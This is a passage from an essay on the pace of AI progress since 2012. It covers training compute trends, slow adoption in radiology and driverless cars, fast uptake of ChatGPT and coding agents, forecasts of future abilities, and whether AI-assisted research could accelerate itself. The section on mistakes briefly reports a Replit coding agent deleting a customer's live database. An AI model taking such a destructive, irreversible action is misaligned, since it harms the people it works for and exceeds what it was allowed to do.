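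| April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Teamwork with hidden information | Self-play, reinforcement learning | 7 × 10²² | Use most of Dota's characters |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | New tasks from a few examples | Transformer, web text | 3 × 10²³ | Follow instructions dependably |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Helpful conversation | GPT-3.5, human feedback | Not disclosed | Avoid inventing facts |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Good results on school and professional exams | A larger training run | 2 × 10²⁵ | Most tasks that take people over a few minutes |
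| September 2024 | o1-preview | Long reasoning before answering | Language models, checkable problems | Not disclosed | Most tasks that take people over an hour |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Work across a whole software project | Reasoning models, tools | 3 × 10²⁵ (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Most kinds of freelance project |

Compute doesn't rise steadily down the table. The first transformer used several thousand times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, which came a few months later. According to an analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The step from superhuman Go to fluent language therefore required a different network and different training data, but little more compute.

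### Nine orders of magnitude

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet, according to an Our World in Data comparison reprinted by Human Progress. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a billion times AlexNet's figure, or nine orders of magnitude, in line with the nine or ten that Besiroglu mentioned to Patel.

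A billion is about 2³⁰. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 154 months after AlexNet's victory, so compute doubled on average every

154 / 30 ≈ 5.1 months

Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months. At that rate, it would have grown only about 150-fold between AlexNet and Grok 4.

Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and multiplying that by the growth in cost gives about 5.2-fold. The periods don't match exactly, but better chips clearly explain the smaller part of the growth. Developers also train models for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that this accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018.

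Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. If an improvement halves the operations a given result requires, it is worth as much as a second set of chips. Researchers therefore often speak of "effective compute":

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in Situational Awareness that argues for rapid progress, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year. His evidence is strongest for image recognition between 2012 and 2021. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which is only about a quarter of an order of magnitude a year. Over 13 years, Aschenbrenner's rate gives a total gain of about 6.5 orders of magnitude,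 compared with about 3 at Hernandez and Brown's rate.

The lower estimate measures savings at one modest level of performance, and some improvements mainly help large models, so neither rate holds for every system. Algorithms and compute also depend on each other. Researchers need many training runs to find out which ideas work, and the transformer became important because it could use more chips.

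The effect of data is harder to separate from that of compute, because training on more text also uses more compute. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 2.3 times as many weights and 50 times as much text as GPT-3, so training took about 115 times the compute. Nearly all the extra compute went into training on more text. Human feedback added very little data and compute but made a large difference to users.

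These figures cover only the final training run and leave out failed runs and experiments. They are also becoming less complete. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers no longer publish the size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Where Epoch AI has to infer a model's compute from its test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error hardly matters across nine orders of magnitude, but it makes comparisons between two recent models unreliable. Epoch AI doesn't give a figure for o1, because reasoning models also use a lot of compute while they answer, which raises their scores without more training.

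### Radiology

Deep learning first came close to human-level performance in image recognition, and reading medical scans seemed an obvious use. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

A year later, in *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2017) trained a network on about 112,000 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists on 420 images. Hospitals needed more than accurate pneumonia detection to start replacing radiologists in 2018.

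Demand for radiologists rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

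By Mousa's count, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but most detect a particular condition in a particular kind of scan. A hospital trying to cover all of a radiologist's reading would need dozens of them and would still have gaps.

The models also did worse at hospitals other than those where they were trained. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) showed that a network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, so recognising the hospital raised the network's score on the test data, but it didn't help at a new hospital.

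Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa et al., 2013), an observational study of hospital radiologists in Vancouver, found that they spent about 36% of their time reading images. By the bottleneck formula, even instant and perfect reading would let each of them do only 1/(1 − 0.36), or 1.56, times as much work. Hospitals could absorb that increase by ordering more scans.

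AI has worked better as a second reader. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative in the MASAI trial of 80,000 Swedish women. Software rated each scan's risk, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. The radiologists did 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group, and found 244 cancers compared with 203. These results came seven years after Hinton's forecast, and a radiologist still read every scan.

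### Driverless cars

Cars that drove themselves most of the way existed long before AlexNet. In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon University researchers crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98% of the journey while they worked the pedals. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course with no one on board, in a race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel.

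Google's car project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. That was five years after the Austin ride and 15 after the desert race. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is about 21 million a year, or 0.2% of the 11 billion trips that Uber's customers took worldwide in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* nevertheless describes autonomous vehicles as having "reached mass-scale deployment".

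Much of the delay came from rare events. A demonstration can avoid snow, roadworks and a child running after a ball, but a taxi service eventually meets all of them. Proving that a car is safe also takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. If r is the human rate, the answer is

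−ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover enough miles to establish its rate of deaths. Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers can measure their rate sooner. Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 57 million miles, but that distance is still too short to establish the rate of deaths.

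A single accident can also set a company back by years. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Companies also need cars, sensors, depots, detailed maps and often a regulator's permission for each new city.

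### ChatGPT and coding agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 700 million weekly users in July 2025, equal to about a tenth of the world's adults, and found that more than 70% of their messages were unrelated to paid work.

The delay looks longer if we count from when the underlying ability appeared. GPT-3 wrote fluent text in 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT, and programmers could already build products on it. OpenAI then trained better models, used human feedback to make them follow instructions, and put the result on a free web page. Demand appeared as soon as ordinary people could use the system without learning how to prompt it.

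The gap between test results and use was even shorter in programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reported that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt. A week before the paper appeared, GitHub had released a preview of Copilot, an autocomplete tool based on Codex. Programmers found the tool useful even though the model failed most of the test problems on its first attempt.

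Agents took longer to become good, but then spread just as fast. In October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of open-source software problems that has since been discredited. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview four months later and made it generally available in May 2025. By November its sales were running at $1 billion a year, according to Anthropic.

### Mistakes, rules, equipment and checking

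A short calculation helps explain why 29% was enough for programmers while far higher success rates were useless for taxis. Suppose a correct result is worth b, checking costs c, and a wrong result costs a further L. Using the system pays off on average if its success rate is above

(c + L) / (b + L)

A coding agent might save $50 of a programmer's time when it is right. If checking its work costs $10 each time and undoing a bad change costs another $10, the agent breaks even if it is right one time in three. A driverless taxi might save $5 of a driver's pay per ride. If a fatal crash costs $10 million and nobody on board can prevent it, the company loses money if there is more than one such crash per two million rides. Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes than that, so the public and regulators will demand a lower rate than the company needs to break even.

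In this formula, the harm from an error depends on whether someone can catch it in time. A car crash is obvious, but only after it happens. Programmers run tests before they release a change, and their tools keep every earlier version, so they can usually reverse a mistake in minutes. One exception came in July 2025, when an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

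ChatGPT succeeded even though many of its users can't tell whether its answers about history or medicine are right. A wrong answer to a casual question usually does them little harm, and when the consequences are more serious, the user bears them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. A hospital or a taxi company can't pass responsibility to its customers in this way.

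The speed of adoption also depended partly on how much new equipment each system needed. ChatGPT reached people through phones and computers they already owned, and coding agents run in software that programmers already use. Waymo, by contrast, needs another car for every few dozen daily rides it adds. Radiology is a less clear case. The software needed little new machinery because hospitals already had digital scanners, but each product had to work with the hospital's record systems and get through regulatory review.

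We can't tell from four cases which of these obstacles matters most, because in both radiology and driving, errors can do serious harm, regulation is strict and checking is slow. Comparing two uses of AI in the same hospitals is more informative. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The doctor corrects the draft before signing it, while the conversation is still fresh, and American regulators generally don't treat the software as a medical device. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, more than 7,000 doctors used scribes in about 2.5 million consultations in just over a year. Hospitals can therefore adopt AI quickly when a doctor can check its work easily. However, the group estimated that the scribes saved nearly 16,000 hours in total, or less than half a minute per consultation.

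## What the record since 2012 implies about the pace to come

The history of deep learning shows how quickly people adopted systems that already existed. Besiroglu used the same history to estimate when AI will gain the abilities it still lacks. He counted the major abilities AI had gained so far, worked out how often they arrived, and applied that rate to the ones he thought were missing.

### Counting unlocks by years and by compute

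A capability unlock is a broad new ability that earlier systems lacked and later ones share. In 2025, Besiroglu listed three to Patel: games, language and reasoning. They had arrived roughly once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He said that long-term coherence, independent action, and a full grasp of images and sound might still be missing.

For three missing abilities, the two rates give very different answers:

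3 abilities × 3 years = 9 years

3 abilities × 3 orders of magnitude = 9 orders of magnitude

Nine years from the interview is 2034. But three more unlocks would take nine orders of magnitude more compute, which means training runs a billion times larger than those of 2025. Besiroglu thought that perhaps three or four orders were left before data centres, power supplies and chip factories would take up a sizeable share of world output. By his estimate, compute can grow enough for one more unlock, and the other two would require cheaper chips or a richer world.

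We can turn the compute estimate into a rough date for the third ability. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so at that rate it would grow by three and a half orders by about 2030. Suppose that spending then grows only as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, while the compute each dollar buys continues to grow 1.49-fold a year. Compute would then grow by 0.19 orders a year, and the remaining five and a half orders would take another 30 years, until around 2060.

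That calculation leaves out better algorithms. If we include them, each past unlock took more "effective" compute, but future effective compute also grows faster. The third ability then arrives around 2047 if algorithms improve by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, or around 2044 if they improve by half an order of magnitude. Both dates are close to the 2045 that Erdil gave Patel, but he reached his differently. He told Barnett that he saw no trend to extend, so he used a very uncertain guess based on how much useful computation evolution might have needed.

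### Limits to compute growth

Besiroglu's three or four orders of magnitude come from analyses of energy supply and chip production. Patel said AI used about 5% of the most advanced chip-making capacity in 2025. If factories switched the rest from phones and other products to AI, the supply of AI chips would rise 20-fold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Any further increase requires new factories or better chips.

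Cost is another limit. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold for every fivefold increase in compute. At that rate, a run with 1,000 times as much compute costs about 220 times as much, and one with 10,000 times as much compute costs about 1,300 times as much. If a training run cost $500 million in 2025, runs of those sizes would cost roughly $110 billion and $650 billion. The second figure is more than half a percent of world output.

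Text may run out sooner. Situational Awareness notes that a large copy of the web contains about 30 trillion tokens after simple removal of duplicates, only twice the 15 trillion used for Llama 3, and that repeating text stops helping after about 16 passes. Developers commonly split additional compute evenly between a larger model and more text, so a run with 1,000 times Llama 3's compute would need about 32 times (√1,000) as much text. That is about 480 trillion tokens, the amount that 16 passes over the 30 trillion would supply. Such a run would use less than 100 times the compute of the largest run of 2025.

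Aschenbrenner expects developers to overcome the shortage of text with artificial training data and with models that learn from their own attempts. Reinforcement learning already does some of this, but it may not make up for the shortage in fields where answers are hard to check.

Slower compute growth matters even to people who expect transformative AI. Erdil and Barnett agreed that it is most likely to arrive while compute is still growing quickly. In 2025 Erdil put the chance of AI matching the human brain by 2030 at about 15%, with training runs of around 10³⁰ operations, although his median estimate was decades later. He estimated that a brain uses perhaps 10²⁴ operations to learn, and language models had already used more than that in training. He concluded that AI software was much less efficient than the brain and that nobody knew how fast it was catching up.

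### What counts as an unlock

If AI gained n unlocks in T years and still lacks m, the counting argument gives a wait of

T × m/n

At a pace of three unlocks in ten years, the three still missing would take another ten. Counting image recognition, translation and following instructions as separate unlocks would make unlocks more frequent, but dividing the missing abilities just as finely would make that list longer too. The estimate depends only on the ratio of missing abilities to gained ones, which nobody can observe.

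Barnett made his own count and thought three or four missing abilities would imply a wait of 10 to 15 years. Erdil doubted that the list was complete. He said that people in 2010 could also have believed that only one or two problems were left, and that each advance had exposed weaknesses nobody had paid attention to. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to ask models what would happen if someone moved one object resting on another. Models became good at such questions, but the economy didn't change much. If the true list is twice as long as Besiroglu's, the wait doubles.

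It also matters whether unlocks have to come one at a time. Suppose each missing ability takes three years on average and researchers work on all three at once. If the waiting times are independent and an arrival is equally likely at any moment, the average wait for the last one is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 years

instead of nine. However, researchers were already working on language while others built game-playing systems, so Besiroglu's three-year average may already include the benefit of parallel work.

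The compute version is weaker on this point. An ability doesn't use up compute, so one thousandfold increase could help with all three. Past unlocks also weren't evenly spaced in compute, since GPT-3 needed little more than AlphaGo Zero, so the figure of nine orders of magnitude is only an average over very few cases.

Progress since the interview also looks faster than either rate. In 19 months, the usual growth in compute would add only about 1.1 orders of magnitude. Yet by November 2026 a Claude model had finished a Pokémon game from screenshots, and another had organised an eight-day software project. These are advances in all three areas Besiroglu named, but not complete unlocks, because no model yet meets Epoch's standard for an employee.

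### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean removing the simple limitations that keep models from using the intelligence they already have. His first example was a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. He estimated that letting a model write out its steps could help with reasoning as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Tools, scaffolding and better training after the main run together raised GPT-4's score on an early set of METR's agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

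He expected the largest gain from letting models think for longer. At 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of human thought, and millions correspond to months. In the board game Hex, a researcher found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models followed the same rule, four orders more thinking would be worth

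4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 orders of magnitude

of training compute. Aschenbrenner compared that to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A game with exact rules is thin evidence for office work, but reasoning models did later improve greatly by thinking for longer.

Patel used the same argument against the counting method. Adding reasoning to a base model, like adding chat, seemed to have taken very little extra compute. If independent action is similar, developers won't need three more orders of magnitude of compute to add it.

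Besiroglu replied that these steps look easy only in hindsight. Besides the training text, a reasoning model needed tens of thousands of graphics processors, and it had to run fast, because a model that produces only a couple of tokens a second is not very useful. He expected that whatever made agents work would also look fairly simple afterwards, although getting there might take years of improvements in hardware and methods.

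Patel pointed out that in 2015 there was nothing to build on, whereas developers now had capable language models. Erdil replied that AlphaZero had once looked like a foundation too. Besiroglu's answer is right about the past, but he didn't say how much of the supporting work is still missing. He imagined looking back on the solution in "five years or three years time", which allows for a fairly early date.

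In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that models had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer, mostly didn't think before answering, couldn't work alone for days, and knew little about the user or the company. By late 2026 models reasoned before answering, used computers and worked for days on software, though their memory still consisted largely of notes. Developers had removed several of the limitations quickly, as he predicted. But he also expected the result to look like a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027. Models without most of those limitations still fall short of an employee, which suggests that his list was incomplete.

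### Extending other trends

The economist Robin Hanson likes to extrapolate the automated share of the economy, which gives the wait of centuries that Erdil rejected. In recent surveys, the share of hours that American workers say AI saves them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in seven quarters. If the share keeps rising by 0.34 percentage points a year, it will take about 285 years to reach 100%. If it instead keeps growing by 20% a year, it will take 21 years. Both calculations fit the same two figures, and saved hours are only a rough proxy for automated work.

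Extrapolating from task length gives much earlier dates. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours would take 7.4 more doublings. Models would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on paid freelance projects, have risen even faster. If the trend in the odds of success continued, the success rate would reach 95% around the end of 2027.

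| Trend | Assumption | End point and date |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours saved | Same number of points each year | All hours, after about 285 years |
| Working hours saved | Same percentage growth each year | All hours, about 2047 |
| Unlocks | One every three years | Three more abilities, 2034 |
| Unlocks | Fixed effective compute for each | Three more abilities, 2044 to 2047 |
| Task length | Doubling every four to seven months | Year-long test tasks, 2028 to 2030 |
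| Remote Labor Index | Odds double every 2.7 months | 95% of projects, end of 2027 |

These trends conflict partly because they have different endpoints. A system that completes 95% of self-contained freelance projects may still be unable to run a department. A year-long task, as METR defines it, has clear instructions and a checkable result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check. If that is right, models could reach a one-year horizon in one kind of work long before they reach it in others.

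Economic trends are likely to give dates that are too late, whereas test trends are likely to give dates that are too early. The share of hours saved can stay low while systems gain abilities, then rise suddenly once they have all the abilities a job needs. Erdil accepted this when Barnett raised it. Aschenbrenner also expected a jump, because companies must do a lot of work to fit in a half-capable system but could give a job to a drop-in AI remote worker without that work.

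Naam thinks the error in test trends is very large, because the tasks that AI completes dependably inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the forecasts imply. The AI Futures Project, a research group whose forecasts of very capable AI he criticises, originally used time horizons to predict when AI could take over programming. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon AI would need for that, or whether any finite one is enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon's growth will itself speed up, and the assumption a forecaster makes about this can change the predicted date enormously.

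They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assume that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is 1.5 and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. Uplift measures real work instead of test tasks, but reliable figures for it are hard to get.

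### How earlier forecasts turned out

Erdil has been open about his mistakes. In a written discussion in November 2023, he expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to become good at olympiad mathematics. He also thought the leading laboratories might have annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion in ten years, but Anthropic alone passed $30 billion within three. By 2025 he considered the revenue mistake his most important one, because revenue is an objective measure and closer to economic usefulness than mathematics is.

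Other forecasters also predicted slower progress than occurred. The table draws on *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with 18 months of events. Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel of experts and other forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events.

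| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
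| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. He had assumed that the pace of progress would be about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued. He had also underestimated how much progress it represented when low scores doubled. A rise from 2% to 4% looks much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, but it can represent as much progress.

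The largest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, written in the proof-checking language Lean.

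Forecasts of wider economic effects did much better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. People underestimated what the models would do and how much customers would pay, but they were right that the economy as a whole would change little.

Company leaders mostly erred in the other direction. Todd found that what they forecast for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic made a larger forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The recent results in mathematics fit part of that description, but mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check.

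*AI 2027* (2025) is harder to grade because it is a story about one possible future. It describes month by month how AI might take over programming and then AI research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who wrote it, considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027 would take 37 to 47 months, ending between mid-2028 and early 2029. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

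Some of the tests from the 2025 interviews are still open:

- **Booking a flight.** Erdil expected agents to do this properly by the end of 2025. He gave no success rate, so the forecast is difficult to grade, and he said in advance that passing would mean little.
- **An unfamiliar game.** Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model finished an arbitrary new game from the Steam store. Models have learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but Erdil still treats beating any Steam game as a forecast for 2027.
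- **$500 billion in revenue.** Besiroglu gave OpenAI about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion and said that only something like $500 billion would change his view much. Its annualised revenue in November 2026 was about a tenth of that.
- **Another hundredfold of scale.** Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that training with 100 times as much compute would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach that scale in autumn 2028.

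### Why forecasters don't revise all the way

Erdil's forecasts have mostly moved earlier, though the wording of the question varied. In 2023 he expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 40 years, or around 2063. In 2025 he said 30 years, or about 2055, in the podcast with Barnett, and 2045 to Patel. His median for full automation is now 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

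Barnett asked him why, if he kept shortening his forecasts, he didn't "update all the way" to the short ones. The question rests on the sound principle that your current probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold next year. If you can predict that next year's evidence will make you more confident, you should be more confident today.

A series of revisions in one direction can still be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress will be fast. Each year brings either surprising results or none, and surprises have a probability of 80% if progress is fast and 40% if it is slow. After one surprising year, the probability of fast progress is

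(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 1/3

After a second surprising year the probability is 50%, and after a third it is 67%. Each revision is correct, and all of them go in the same direction. Had the first year brought no surprise, the probability would have fallen to about 8%. At the outset, the chance of three surprising years in a row was about 15%, so three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of bias, though ten would be much stronger evidence. Erdil made the same defence when he told Barnett that he hadn't revised often enough to suspect a bias, but he has revised again since.

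Other forecasters have both lengthened and shortened their timelines. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year hadn't happened. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than before but not by much. Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for fully autonomous programming to the early 2030s, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who leads the group, had moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A forecaster who revised fully after either change would have had to revise again at the next one.

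The revisions of November 2026 are more suspicious. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and many people sharply shortened their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks they were correcting an earlier failure to take the companies' own statements seriously. He points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. It is sensible to discount a company's claims about itself until outsiders check them, but ignoring them altogether makes later revisions predictable, which is the mistake Barnett was asking about.

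His question leaves open which forecast to adopt, though. Barnett conceded that revising all the way might mean adopting his own view, with large economic effects in 10 to 15 years, rather than Kokotajlo's much shorter one. The record justifies forecasting new abilities sooner, especially where a computer can check the work. There is much less reason to expect the economy to change on the same schedule, since forecasts of GDP and employment didn't underestimate the pace of change.

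### Current forecasts

The shortest forecasts now come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Eli Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. Zvi puts the chance of it happening in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

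Other forecasters give more weight to later dates. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander also separates AI that could do most office jobs from AI that does them, and gives a 50% chance that the second will follow within ten years of the first. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a stricter standard in its spring 2026 survey, under which AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's answers also assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

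| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Redwood Research (Ryan Greenblatt) | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
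| Astral Codex Ten | AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals in all non-physical jobs | Median 2050 |

The panel's estimate of 2050 deserves some scepticism, because its members underestimated the pace of progress on most of the questions Todd could check. The panel's stricter standard explains part of the difference between its estimate and the other forecasts, but probably not all of it.

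Arvind Narayanan expects AI to spread like earlier technologies but gives no date. In a talk that AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He made an exception to his general view for a break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) finds the year's evidence for short timelines less decisive than it first appears, and calls the gap between clean test tasks and messy work one of the largest unresolved questions.

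Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on much when Patel brought them together in November. Their main dispute is over whether AI that helps with AI research will set off a self-reinforcing acceleration without a large increase in chips or data. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

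## Whether AI that is good at research can supply what is missing

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a feedback loop. AI systems that program well could speed up the research that produces their successors, and those successors might gain the abilities that today's systems lack. If the loop is strong enough, AI's weakness at ordinary work won't last long.

### The feedback argument step by step

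1. AI systems become good at programming and at other parts of AI research.
2. AI companies use them to test more ideas in the same time.
3. Researchers therefore find better training methods sooner, including methods that supply missing abilities.
4. The resulting systems are also better at research, so the next round goes faster.
5. Systems with the missing abilities take on ordinary work that earlier ones couldn't do.

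Suppose a researcher has 30 ideas for letting a model keep learning after its release, and each takes her two days to program. Alone, she would need 60 working days, so she would probably try only the best few. With agents writing the code, she could have all 30 ready within a week. If one of them works, the next model can learn a company's habits on the job, even though the agents that helped build it could not.

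The argument doesn't require AI to do all the research. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### Where the loop could break

The 30 versions still have to run. If each needs a week of training and the researcher has enough chips for two at a time, all 30 take 15 weeks, however quickly the agents write the code. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power, according to the Russian technology report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a team's output were proportional to its size, losing 40% of its people would cancel out a 1.67-fold increase in output per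 person (1/0.6). The staff would give up a smaller share of their computing power than of their colleagues, which suggests that computing power is the scarcer of the two.

Scarce chips make it more important to choose the right experiments, and people are still better at this than AI. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some specialists in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents also struggle to plan experiments, and that their work can need substantial correction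 even when it looks finished.

Research can also get harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose that each time AI software doubles in efficiency, research becomes u times as fast, but the next doubling takes d times as much work. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × d/u

In this example, the last doubling took 12 months, and each doubling lets AI make researchers 1.5 times as fast (u = 1.5). If each doubling also takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before (d = 1.3), the next two take 10.4 and 9.0 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If d is 1.7, they take 13.6 and 15.4 months, and progress slows because the work grows faster than the researchers speed up.

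The most serious obstacle to AI doing ordinary work may be a lack of training data, and faster experiments don't supply that data. Researchers could avoid this problem with a method that learns from very few examples, and agents might help them find one. Otherwise, they need simulated workplaces to train models in, and OpenAI's agents succeed on only 29% of tasks that involve building environments for training and evaluating models, one of their lowest rates.

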